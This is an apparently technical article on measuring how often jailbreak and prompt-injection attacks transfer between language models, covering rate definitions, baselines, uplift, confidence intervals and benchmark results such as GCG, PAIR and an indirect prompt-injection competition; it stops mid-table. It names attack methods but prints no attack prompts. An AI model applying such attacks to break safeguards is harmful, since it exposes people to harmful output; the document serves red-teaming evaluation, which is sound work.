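In a hypothetical study, testers make 100 attack prompts for each of six behaviors. The source model is easy to break on the first behavior and hard to break on the other five.

| Behavior | Prompts that worked on the source | Of these, prompts that also work on the target | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
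| 3 to 6 | 2 each | 0 each | 0% each |
| Total | 100 | 82 | |

The pooled conditional rate is 82/100, or 82%. The behavior-averaged rate is (90 + 50 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6, or 23%. The any-prompt rate is 2/6, or 33%.

All six behaviors had equal weight before the filter. Afterwards, each behavior's weight in the pooled rate is proportional to how often the source failed on it, so the first behavior has 90% of the weight. In general,

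pooled rate = behavior-averaged rate + Cov(n, s/n) / mean of n,

where Cov is the covariance across behaviors between the number of prompts and the success rate. The second term is 59 points here. It is positive whenever the behaviors with the most surviving prompts also transfer best, which is what we would expect if the same requests are easy on both models.

The joint rate avoids the problem because it keeps the failed prompts in the denominator. It is 82/600, or 13.7%, whether we pool the prompts or average over behaviors.

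Averaging over behaviors can let a few prompts determine the result. If one more prompt for behavior 3 had transferred, the behavior-averaged rate would have risen by 8 points and the pooled rate by one. Behaviors with no source successes also drop out of both conditional rates. If the test had included four such behaviors, the any-prompt rate would be 33% over the six remaining behaviors but 20% over all ten, so readers need both counts.

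The any-prompt rate has a different imbalance, since behavior 1 gets 90 chances and the others get two. Testers can correct for this by working out the chance that k randomly chosen prompts include at least one success:

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. A behavior with 3 successes in 90 prompts counts as fully broken under the any-prompt rule, but two random prompts would break it only 6.6% of the time. In the table above the correction changes almost nothing, because 81 of the 90 prompts work.

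Some papers avoid unequal weights by counting the condition in behaviors too. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) defines transferability as the share of tasks hijacked on the source model that are also hijacked on the target. Transferability averages 82.5% with GPT-5 as the source and 39.1% with DeepSeek-R1. Each task counts once, however many attacks worked on it. If a task has several attacks, the definition doesn't require the same one to work on both models. Allowing different prompts to break the two models could raise the 54% for the invented log (38 of 70 behaviors) to as much as 63% (44 of 70).

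### A share of responses against a share of behaviors

A single comparison can also measure two methods in different units. Huang and colleagues scored their own method on the best of 392 responses per behavior. For GCG, they scored only the response to the last of 500 candidate prompts for each behavior, which gave a success rate of 0.31.

The 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, is close to an any-response rate. It isn't exactly one because the judge checked only one of the 392 responses, which a scoring model picked. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, checking every response raised the rate only modestly.

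Their repeat also allows a rough comparison by single response, which reverses the order. Generation Exploitation scores about 0.20 under most sampling settings, against GCG's 0.31. The 0.20 comes from a different run, so it can't establish that GCG is the better attack, but it does show that the 58-point lead depends on the unit. To compare the methods by behavior, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of GCG's 500 candidates and counting a behavior as broken if any of them succeeds. GCG's rate can't fall under this test as long as the 392 include the last candidate.

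### Matching the baseline to the unit

The baseline has to use the same unit as the rate it is subtracted from. An any-prompt rate with four prompts per behavior needs a baseline in which each plain request also gets four tries. If the target in the invented log answered 28 of the 100 plain requests at least once in four tries, the any-prompt uplift would be 44 − 28 = 16 points, rather than the 24 points calculated from the single-try baseline of 20%. The correction can be much larger, as with the rise from 0.31 to 0.83 on Llama 2 7B.

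A pooled rate needs a baseline weighted by the number of prompts for each behavior. In the six-behavior example, suppose the target always answers the plain request for behavior 1 and always refuses the other five. It answers one plain request in six, or 17%, and subtracting that from the pooled 82% gives an uplift of 65 points. This is far too high. Of the 100 pooled prompts, 90 are for behavior 1, which the target answers without a jailbreak, so the matching baseline is 90%.

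| Figure | Under attack | Matching baseline | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 82% | 90% | −8 points |
| Behavior-averaged rate | 23.3% | 16.7% | 6.7 points |
| Any-prompt rate | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7 points |

The pooled uplift is negative because nine prompts for behavior 1 turned an answer into a refusal, while only one prompt for the other behaviors did the opposite. If the target's answers varied between tries, the any-prompt baseline would need 90 tries for behavior 1 and two for each of the others.

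A best-template rate counts one attempt per behavior, so the right baseline is a single plain request per behavior. Testers who choose the template by its results on the target should choose it using half of the behaviors and report the rate on the other half. Otherwise the attack gains an advantage over the baseline from the choice among several templates.

### The rules in two benchmarks and a competition

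*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calculates a success rate for each behavior as the share of its attack prompts that elicit the behavior, with one response per prompt, generated without random sampling. The overall figures match an average that weights all 400 text behaviors equally. For example, GCG's rate on Vicuna 7B is 90% for 200 standard behaviors, 80% for 100 behaviors that come with a context passage and 2% for 100 copyright behaviors. Weighting these rates by the number of behaviors gives the published total of 65.5%. Weighting the three categories equally would give 57.3%, so even a rate averaged over behaviors depends on the mix of behaviors.

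Because *HarmBench* averages over prompts, its rates can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. On Vicuna 7B, an attack called PAP, which has five variants per behavior, scores 18.9%, while the plain requests score 24.3%, so PAP seems worse than no attack. But the any-prompt rate, the share of behaviors that at least one variant breaks, could be anywhere from 18.9%, if all five variants break the same behaviors, to 94.5%, if each breaks different ones. An any-prompt rate would also need a different baseline. Without randomness, the model answers a repeated request the same way, so sending the plain request five times would still give 24.3%. Five harmless rewordings of each request would be a fairer comparison.

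*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 behaviors and evaluates one prompt for each, also without randomness. Each behavior is therefore worth one percentage point, and the pooled, behavior-averaged and any-prompt rates are equal. They stay equal after filtering on source success, because each remaining behavior still has exactly one prompt.

However, the attacks choose that one prompt in different ways. PAIR can try up to 90 candidates for a behavior before it submits one, so its 69% on Vicuna resembles an any-prompt rate. Another entry uses one template, chosen for its popularity, for all 100 behaviors, so its 90% on the same model is a fixed-template rate. Chao and colleagues list the average number of queries next to the success rate when the queries can be counted. The average for PAIR on Vicuna is 34, which shows part of the difference.

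*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that counts by attempt. Its 464 participants tried to make agents carry out harmful actions by placing instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agents read. Each attempt was a *chat*, and participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the chat for judging. The success rate is the number of submissions that passed every judge divided by all chats, after removal of exact duplicates for the same model and behavior. An attack that worked but was not submitted therefore counts as a failure. The competition had 8,648 successes, which is 3.2% of the 271,588 chats and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

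Dziemian and colleagues also report the share of behaviors with at least one success, and the contrast is large.

| Model | Successful attempts | Behaviors broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of about 12,000 | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of about 19,600 | 37 of 37 (100%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is 17 times as vulnerable by the first measure and about three times as vulnerable by the second. Both comparisons are confounded because participants chose how often to attack each model and behavior. The any-prompt figure is also at its maximum for Gemini, so it would be the same for an even more vulnerable model.

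To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and behavior, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model. A target's transfer rate is the number of attacks that succeed against it divided by the number tried. The limit of nine keeps easy behaviors from dominating the pool, but the pooled rate still gives more weight to source models that are easier to attack, with 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Claude Opus 4.5.

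The denominator also includes the attacks that participants had found on the target itself. This matters most for a robust target such as Claude Opus 4.5, which has a transfer rate of 2.5%, or about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks found on it worked again, so at least 22 of the 67 successes are replays rather than transfers. Without those 44 attacks, the rate would be at most 1.7%.

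### Uncertainty when prompts share a behavior

Prompts for the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together, so 400 prompts for 100 behaviors carry less information than 400 unrelated prompts. To see how much less, we can add to the invented log the number of behaviors at each level of success on the target.

| Prompts that succeed, out of four | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 56 |

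If we treat the 400 results as independent, the standard error of the 32.5% is √(0.325 × 0.675/400), or 2.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 28 to 37%. If we instead treat each behavior as one observation, we have 100 success rates with a standard deviation of 40.9 points. The standard error is then 40.9/√100, or 4.1 points, and the interval is about 24 to 41%, which is 75% wider.

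Survey statisticians describe this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With m prompts per behavior it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts for the same behavior. In this log ρ is 0.68 and the design effect is 3.05, so the 400 prompts are worth about 131 independent ones. Doubling the number of prompts per behavior would raise that only to 138, if ρ stayed the same. Doubling the number of behaviors would raise it to 262.

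When behaviors have different numbers of prompts, testers can estimate a 95% confidence interval for the rate by resampling behaviors. They draw behaviors at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test, keep all the prompts for each one drawn, and recalculate the rate. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates is the interval. To compare two targets, they should use the same drawn behaviors for both and record the difference in rates each time.

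In the six-behavior example, treating the 100 prompts as independent gives an interval of about 74 to 90% around the pooled 82%, while resampling by behavior gives an interval from 0 to 88%. The second interval reaches down to 0 because a third of the resamples leave out behavior 1, and their pooled rate is usually close to zero. An interval based on six behaviors is itself unreliable, but its width correctly suggests that we can predict little about a seventh behavior from these data.

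To estimate how new prompts would do on the same six behaviors, one can hold the behaviors fixed and resample prompts within each one. This gives a narrower interval, but the result applies only to those behaviors. Most readers of a transfer rate want to generalize to other harmful requests, so the analysis should treat the behaviors as a sample.

The competition's published intervals look too narrow for that purpose. For agents that use software tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval of 4.68 to 4.96%. That is about the width we would get from 90,000 independent attempts, but these attempts cover at most 18 behaviors. Many also come from the same people, since the 50 most active participants account for about 88% of the activity. The transfer rates for attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 are based on only 44 attacks from at most 17 behaviors.

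Prompts can share a template as well as a behavior. In the test set of Chang and colleagues, 1,212 of the 3,212 attack prompts combine one of 300 requests with one of 91 templates, or about four prompts per request and 13 per template. Some of their intervals come from resampling individual prompts, which treats prompts that share a request or template as independent. Their main result is that sharing a pretraining run raises the correlation between two models in which prompts work by 0.171, with an interval of 0.160 to 0.183. Correcting the interval would not change that conclusion, because even one twice as wide would be far from zero. For smaller differences, testers can resample once by behavior and once by template and report the wider interval, though even that can be too narrow when results depend strongly on both.

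## Comparing transfer across model sizes, families and dates

Researchers often compare transfer rates between targets to find out whether newer or larger models are harder to break. The answer can depend on which rate they compare. Suppose testers send an older target and a newer one the same 100 plain requests, along with one attack prompt for each request.

| | Older target | Newer target | Trend |
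|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline compliance | 40% | 5% | Falls |
| Raw transfer rate | 60% | 30% | Falls |
| Uplift | 20 points | 25 points | Rises |
| Rescaled uplift | 20/60 = 33% | 25/95 = 26% | Falls |

The raw rates show that someone who uses this set of prompts gets half as many harmful answers from the newer model. The newer model is safer both with and without the attack, even though its uplift is higher. Uplift rises whenever baseline compliance falls by more points than compliance under attack, and here the two fell by 35 and 30 points. The attack now accounts for 25 of the newer model's 30 harmful answers, compared with 20 of the older model's 60.

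Of these figures, rescaled uplift best measures how well refusals hold up under attack. Subtracting it from 100% gives the refusal rate under attack divided by the refusal rate without an attack. That ratio is 40/60, or 67%, for the older model and 70/95, or 74%, for the newer one. By this measure the newer model is only slightly more robust, although its raw rate is half the older model's.

The same thing happens with real data. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Vicuna-7B (2023) and Qwen3-8B (2025). With their large-model judge, baseline compliance was 24% for Vicuna and zero for Qwen3. Four of the attacks ended with a single response per request, like the baseline run, so their uplifts are the easiest to interpret.

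| Attack | Raw rate, Vicuna → Qwen3 | Uplift (points) | Rescaled uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 34% → 28% | 10 → 28 | 13% → 28% |
| AutoDAN | 64% → 46% | 40 → 46 | 53% → 46% |
| DeepInception | 32% → 50% | 8 → 50 | 11% → 50% |
| ICA | 44% → 2% | 20 → 2 | 26% → 2% |

AutoDAN follows the pattern of the invented example. GCG's raw rate falls from 34% to 28%, but both corrections turn the fall into a rise. Averaged over all eight attacks, the raw rate falls from 47% to 23%, but uplift is 23 points for both models. These figures are weak evidence of progress between 2023 and 2025, because the attacks were run on each target separately rather than transferred, the two models had different sampling settings, and the fall in GCG's raw rate is a difference of three requests.

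### Giving every target the same test

The refused-only rate covers different behaviors for each target. In the invented example, suppose the attack never turns compliance into refusal, and the older model also answers the five requests the newer one answers. The refused-only rates are then 20/60 for the older model and 25/95 for the newer one. But the newer model's 95 refusals include 35 requests the older model answered when asked plainly.

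Those 35 behaviors could change the conclusion. If the attack breaks 13 of them on the newer model, it breaks 12 of the 60 that both models refuse, and the rate on this common set falls from 33% to 20%, a clear improvement. If it breaks only 4 of the 35, it breaks 21 of the common 60, and the rate rises slightly, from 33% to 35%. Both cases have the same baseline and raw rates, so distinguishing them requires the results for individual behaviors.

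A common set gives every target the same test, but it keeps the requests that models refuse most readily. It also shrinks with each permissive model that testers add. If a third model refuses only 30 of the common 60, the set halves, and the first two models' rates may change without any retesting. In the data of Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 and Qwen3 refused all 50 plain requests, so the common set is the 38 that Vicuna refused. GCG's success rate on those 38 could be from 13% to 45% for Vicuna and from 5% to 37% for Qwen3, so the published totals don't show which model did better on the common set.

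Testers can keep the selected set stable by using a fixed group of reference models from outside the comparison to choose it. They still need to run a baseline on each target. If they also report results for the full set, readers can see how much the selection affects the results.

### Weak and robust sources

Comparisons between source models raise the same issue. Suppose testers make 400 prompts on each of two sources, one weak and one robust. On the weak source, 200 prompts succeed, and 60 of those also work on the target. On the robust source, 20 succeed, and 12 of those also work on the target. The robust source has twice the conditional transfer rate (60% against 30%) but a fifth of the joint rate (3% against 15%). Its few successes may be stronger attacks, or they may cover only the easiest behaviors. As with two attacks, testers can check this by comparing only behaviors that have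 a success on both sources, with one prompt per behavior from each.

Some evidence suggests that robust source models produce better attacks. Ball and colleagues found that strings made on Llama worked better on Qwen than strings made on Qwen did on Llama. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that attacker models trained against weaker targets transferred less well to other families. An attacker trained against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 85.9% of the time on those two families and 89.6% on Qwen 2.5, which it had not trained against. These are raw rates, so the higher rate on Qwen may mean that it is easier to break. The attacker also holds a new conversation with each target, so the results may not apply to fixed prompts.

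A joint rate can be low because an attack is weak or because it doesn't transfer. Cai and colleagues found high transfer from large to small models for GCG, but rates mostly below 0.2 for AutoDAN, with a peak of 0.53. They suggest that AutoDAN's prompts are more specific to the model they were made for. But their rate counts only prompts that succeed on both models, so if AutoDAN broke a large model only 20% of the time, its joint rate couldn't exceed 0.2 even if every successful prompt also worked on the small model.

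### Trigger transfer among 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested *triggers*, the nonsense strings that GCG adds to a request, on 13 open models. They use uplift as their main measure because some models have high attack success rates without any trigger. Their version, ΔASR, sets negative values to zero.

The triggers were made and tested on the same 25 requests, with three triggers for each source model or group of source models. Each target gave one response per request, without random sampling, and the Llama Guard classifier labeled the response as harmful or not.

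Six of the 13 models had safety training by *preference optimization*, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. The 2024 version of the paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, lists how often each model gave a harmful response without a trigger.

| Safety training by preference optimization | Baseline | Other models | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
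| Gemma 2B | 8% | Koala 7B | 32% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | Guanaco 7B | 16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | MPT 7B | 12% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | Guanaco 13B | 8% |
| Starling α | 0% | Vicuna 7B | 8% |
| Starling β | 0% | Vicuna 13B | 0% |
| | | OpenChat 3.5 | 0% |

Meade and colleagues first made triggers on three groups of source models that earlier research had found effective. These triggers had a mean ΔASR close to zero on all six preference-optimized models. Some transferred to MPT, Guanaco 7B and Koala, but OpenChat resisted them. Triggers made on the preference-optimized models didn't transfer consistently either.

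They then compared Llama 2 7B and Starling β with models that were safety-trained by fine-tuning on example responses. When they tuned triggers directly on each model, the fine-tuned models reached a ΔASR of 40 points or more within 100 steps, while Llama 2 7B and Starling β were still at zero. Triggers from other models also transferred better to several fine-tuned models, including Koala. Even the best of the 21 sources and groups of sources achieved almost no transfer to Llama 2 7B or Starling β.

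Raw rates would have led to the same main conclusion. Five of the six preference-optimized models have a baseline of zero, so their raw rates equal their ΔASR. The baseline averages 1% for these six models and 11% for the other seven, so raw rates would widen the gap between the groups by nearly 10 points. Rescaling would also widen the gap, because it divides by a smaller number for models with higher baselines.

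Individual models would look different, however. A trigger with no effect would have a raw rate of 32% on Koala and 16% on Guanaco 7B, which readers could mistake for transfer.

Setting negative values to zero introduces a small bias in the same direction. If three triggers changed Koala's success rate by +8, 0 and −8 points, the average change would be zero, but setting the negative value to zero first would raise it to 2.7 points. This bias doesn't affect a model with a baseline of zero, because its success rate cannot fall. The bias is much too small to explain a gap of 40 points.

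The evidence on transfer within a family is weaker. Meade and colleagues found that triggers didn't transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But triggers made on the 13B model had an average ΔASR of only 4 points on that model itself. Because they added so few successes there, their failure on the 7B model doesn't show whether the two sizes share weaknesses.

It's also unclear whether preference optimization caused the robustness. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of one small model on the same data, one with fine-tuning and one with preference optimization. Triggers broke both about equally fast and equally often, so the closest thing to a controlled comparison didn't reproduce the gap. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the data insufficient, for preference optimization to work well. The developers of the robust models may have done more safety training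 overall, and several models had also gone through extensive testing by people trying to break them.

### Larger and more capable targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested 29 targets against 22 attacker models, using four attack methods. The attackers wrote new prompts for each target, so this isn't a transfer test, but it covers an unusually wide range of sizes and families. Targets that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were harder to break. Four early Llama models were much more robust than this trend predicts, but later Llama releases were not.

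The study uses 50 behaviors as its denominator and counts an attack on a behavior as successful if any of up to 25 attempts works. For each target, it plots the highest rate that any attacker and method achieved. Every target had the same safety system prompt, which kept compliance with plain requests low, so subtracting these baselines should not change the trend.

Panfilov and colleagues found that success fell gradually as targets approached the strongest attacker's capability, then rapidly once they passed it. Counting the best of 25 attempts can produce a similar curve, so switching to a rate per attempt could change the curve's shape. If attempts are independent, a fall from 20% to 10% per attempt lowers the best-of-25 rate only from 99.6% to 93%, while a fall from 10% to 2% lowers it from 93% to 40%.

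In the 2026 MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks affect the smaller models more than the larger ones, whether measured by uplift or by raw rate. Maple and colleagues report a mean uplift of about 21 points for the three smaller models. The average over all eight is 7.6 points, so the five larger ones must average about −0.5. The larger models could have the higher raw rate only if their baseline were more than 21 points above that of the smaller models. But the average baseline is 11.1%, so even if the smaller models answered no plain requests, the larger models' baseline would average only 17.7%.

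Size may still not be the cause. The smaller models include Qwen 2.5 7B, which generated the prompts for one attack. The researchers also used that model when choosing which versions of the attacks to include, and they warn that its uplift may be too high as a result. The type of attack matters too. A small model may fail to decode a disguised request and so respond harmlessly, while a larger one decodes it and either complies or refuses. Averaging results from such attacks with those from ordinary role-play could hide two opposite trends.

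*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tests transfer from a small model to a larger one, using the small model to choose which attacks to send. When the small model was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, about 82% of attempts succeeded on the 27-billion-parameter version. This is a raw rate, which doesn't account for how often the larger model answers the same requests without an attack. If it answered 10% of the plain requests, the uplift would be 72 points, but if it answered 60%, the uplift would be 22.

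Baselines make the biggest difference in a test of image-based attacks from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026). The researchers made the attack on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tried it on two much larger commercial models. The attack's raw rates were 26% on GPT-5 and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no attack, the rates were 24% and 30%, so uplift was 2 points on GPT-5 and −10 points on Claude. These uplifts are hardly evidence of any transfer, though the paper describes the result as limited transfer and attributes it to the difference in size.

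*JailBound* (2026) tests whether attacks made on Qwen 2.5 14B transfer to several model families. Among the representative targets, transfer was highest to Qwen3.5-9B and much weaker to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper gives the starting prompts' success rates in a separate table, where they are easy to overlook, and only for targets that appear in both experiments. Comparing the two tables shows how much the optimization added for those targets. A high transfer rate to any other target could mean that the starting prompts already worked.

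### Successive releases

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Two attack methods covered all three models: TAP, which adapts its prompts to the target's responses, and PAP, which doesn't. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of five judge models classified the response as harmful. Many attempts got an empty response, so Franco also calculated rates that exclude those attempts.

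| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a non-empty response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| TAP, non-empty responses only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAP, non-empty responses only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Both methods, all attempts | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Both methods, if one judge of five is enough | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |

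Fable 5 is the most robust in every row, but its advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP almost disappears when the denominator excludes empty responses. Franco concludes that the advantage came mostly from declining to reply. That fairly describes how the model avoided harm, but it doesn't mean that the two models are equally robust when they do reply. Each model left a different set of requests unanswered, so the second TAP row compares the models on different requests. It would be fairer to compare them only on requests that all three replied to. Empty responses belong in the denominator when measuring exposure, because an attacker gets nothing from them.

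Opus 4.8 has a higher success rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two of the five judges are enough to count a success, but Fable 5.1 has the higher rate if at least three must agree. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which could account for part of its higher rates.

The study doesn't report baselines, so readers can't calculate uplift. Some requests are about topics such as medical and financial advice, which models may answer without a jailbreak. The success rates are so low that a difference of a few percentage points between baselines could change the ranking. In the 23-model test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a baseline of 8.4%, higher than any of the three combined rates under the four-judge rule.

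*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports attacks first run in May 2026 and later repeated on GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same two sets of requests and the same judging rules. Success fell substantially, and a filter blocked some attacks before they reached the model. Between the two tests, developers had updated their models and the researchers had disclosed the attacks, so the fall may reflect better general robustness, defenses against these particular attacks, or both. If the earlier models answered more plain requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, uplift would also have fallen less than the raw rate.

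A trend can also come from a change in which models a study includes. For example, the MLCommons benchmark's mean uplift fell between 2025 and 2026, but the three smaller models in the 2026 version had a slightly higher mean uplift than the 2025 models did overall.

### Running a comparison

Testers can avoid most of these problems with a fixed design:

1. Choose the behaviors before testing any target, and keep all of them in the published data.
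2. Make the attack prompts on models that aren't among the targets. Save the prompts, record which source each came from, and send the same ones to every target.
3. Use one judge, one system prompt and one number of attempts for all targets, with and without the attack. Have people check a sample of responses from each target.
4. List baseline compliance and the raw transfer rate side by side for each target, along with the numbers of gains and losses.
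5. Calculate the refused-only rate twice, once over each target's own refusals and once over the common set, and give the number of behaviors in each.
6. To study size, compare models from the same family and release. To study dates, compare models of similar size.

A saved set of prompts becomes less informative over time because developers may train newer models to recognize it. Testers can add a second set of recent attacks and report it separately. They can also apply the same jailbreak modifications to harmless requests. If a newer model refuses those too, it may be reacting to the form of the prompt rather than the harm.

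One chart can show all three main figures, with baseline compliance on the horizontal axis, the raw transfer rate on the vertical axis, and one point per target. The diagonal marks where the two rates are equal. A point's height is its raw rate, and its vertical distance above the diagonal is its uplift. Rescaled uplift is that distance divided by the vertical distance from the diagonal to the top of the chart. In the invented example, the older target is at (40, 60) and the newer one is at (5, 30), so the newer point is lower on the chart but further above the diagonal.

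Testers can check whether a trend could be due to chance by resampling the behaviors and reporting how often the trend keeps its direction. For example, if the raw rate falls in 99% of resamples but uplift rises in only 70%, the data support a claim about exposure but not one about uplift.

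## Checking and restating a published transfer rate

Most papers publish transfer rates as percentages, without the individual results. Readers can still use the methods and tables to find out what the researchers counted. They can then convert the published figure into another rate, or at least work out the range that rate must fall in.

### What to look up

The first things to check are the numerator and the denominator, and the formula is a more reliable guide to them than the sentence that introduces it. Cai and colleagues describe their rate as "the proportion of successful jailbreaks that transfer", which would be a conditional rate, but their formula divides by all behaviors, so it gives a joint rate.

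Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code. The percentage itself may then help identify the denominator, because a small denominator can produce only certain percentages. For example, 76.9% can't be a share of 159 behaviors, since 122 of 159 is 76.7% and 123 is 77.4%, but it could be 50 of 65.

The next step is to look for a baseline row, which may be labeled "behavior only", "prompt only" or "no attack". Nguyen and colleagues call theirs "base prompts" and list it in the same table as their eight attacks, scored by the same three judges. Results on harmless requests can't replace this baseline because they don't measure compliance with plain harmful requests. Cai and colleagues, for example, compared jailbreak prompts with ordinary instructions, which almost never drew harmful responses from the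 small models.

The next step is to check which prompts the researchers sent to the target and which models they used to make them. They may have sent every prompt or only those that worked on the source model. In some studies, the researchers had already tuned the attack on the model that the table lists as the target.

The last thing to check is how many attempts each behavior got, whether one success was enough, and whether the headline rate averages several targets. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, a rewriting attack beat the DeepInception attack by 32 points on Vicuna, but the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request while DeepInception drew one. When both could draw at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points.

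### What the totals allow

Suppose a paper reports only the totals from the invented log, that 50% of the 400 attack prompts (200) succeed on the source and 32.5% (130) on the target. The conditional rate depends on how many of the 130 prompts that succeed on the target also succeed on the source. It could be as high as 130/200, or 65%, if all of them do, and as low as zero if all 130 are among the 200 prompts that fail on the source.

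With s for the source success rate and t for the raw transfer rate, both as shares, the conditional rate lies between

max(0, s + t − 1) / s and min(s, t) / s.

The lower limit is above zero only when s + t exceeds 100%, because some prompts must then succeed on both models. If s is 80% and t is 70%, at least half of all prompts succeed on both, and the conditional rate is between 62.5% and 87.5%.

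Now add baseline compliance of 20%. Of the 400 prompts, 80 are for behaviors that the target answers when asked plainly, and 320 are for behaviors it refuses. If all 80 succeed, they account for 80 of the 130 successes, and the refused-only rate is 50/320, or 15.6%. If none of the 80 succeed, all 130 successes are among the 320, and the rate is 40.6%. With b for baseline compliance, the limits are

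max(0, t − b) / (1 − b) and min(1, t / (1 − b)).

The lower limit equals rescaled uplift whenever uplift isn't negative. The formula assumes that every behavior has the same number of attack prompts.

| Figure | Totals used | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional transfer rate | Source 50%, target 32.5% | 0% | 65% | 48% |
| Refused-only rate | Target 32.5%, baseline 20% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 18.75% |
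| Any-prompt rate | Target 32.5%, four prompts for each of 100 behaviors | 33% | 100% | 44% |

An extra assumption can narrow each range. If prompts that worked on the source are at least as likely to work on the target as prompts that failed there, the conditional rate can't be below the raw rate, so its range is 32.5 to 65%. If the attack turns at most a quarter of the target's 80 compliant answers into refusals, at least 60 of those prompts still succeed, and the refused-only rate is at most 70/320, or 21.9%. The true refused-only rate is near the bottom of its original range because the attack turned only ten compliant answers into refusals.

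Losses can be much larger. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, unsafe responses about sexual content fell from 20.31% without an attack to 17.67% with one. The uplift is negative, but the refused-only rate could be anywhere from 0 to 22%, so the attacks may still have turned many refusals into unsafe responses.

If a paper gives the source rate, the target rate and the conditional rate for the same prompts, readers can calculate exactly, rather than bound, the joint rate and the share of prompts that worked only on the target.

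### A baseline row and a combined attack

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG and tested whether its strings transferred to commercial models. They optimized the strings on Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested them on 388 behaviors they hadn't used for tuning. The models are long out of date, but the paper's table of transfer results is more complete than many later ones.

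| Target | Plain request | Best single string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column comes from a row called "Ensemble", which counts a behavior as broken if "at least one suffix works". On GPT-4, subtracting the baseline from this figure leaves an uplift of 38.9 points, or a refused-only rate between 42.3% and 51.0%. Whether success is counted per ensemble or per string matters about as much as the baseline. An attacker who sends only one string per behavior gets 34.5% at best, and even that is slightly high because the best string is chosen by its results on the target.

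PaLM 2 also had more chances than the other models to give a harmful response. Zou and colleagues drew eight responses from it for each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, so trying four strings could yield up to 32 responses per behavior. If the plain requests got only one response each, the baseline of zero is too low for a fair comparison.

The table doesn't give success rates on the source models, so readers can't calculate a conditional rate. It would probably be close to the raw rate, because the two differ little when nearly every attack works on the source. In a separate test, a GCG string tuned on Vicuna 7B worked on 98% of new behaviors on that model. If the transferred strings did equally well on their source models, the 34.5% raw rate on GPT-4 would correspond to a conditional rate between 33.2% and 35.2%.

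The paper also has two inconsistencies. The text gives 53.6% for GPT-4 where the table gives 46.9%, a difference of 26 behaviors. For the open models, a chart's caption describes the bars as averages over the strings, while the text describes them as maximums. Neither inconsistency affects the main conclusion. Zou and colleagues wanted to know whether strings made on open models would work on other models with new requests, and a raw rate with a baseline row is enough to show that.

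### An average that rose from 18.4% to 50.3%

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective that GCG optimizes. Its "T-ASR" is the success rate on a target model, whether or not the prompt worked on the source model. With Llama 3 8B as the source, the reported average T-ASR over seven targets rose from 18.4% to 50.3%.

Success on the source also rose, from 31.5% to 85.2%, so the transfer ratio (the average target rate divided by the source rate) barely changed, from 58% to 59%. This could suggest that the new attack is stronger everywhere but no more transferable, although the ratio rises from 40% to 64% with Llama 2 as the source. The ratio is also no substitute for a conditional rate, because it can exceed 100%, as it does for the old attack on GPT-3.5 (149%).

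The limits on the conditional rate are more informative. The table below calculates them for each of the seven targets and then averages them.

| Source: Llama 3 8B | Old objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the source | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Average raw transfer rate | 18.4% | 50.3% |
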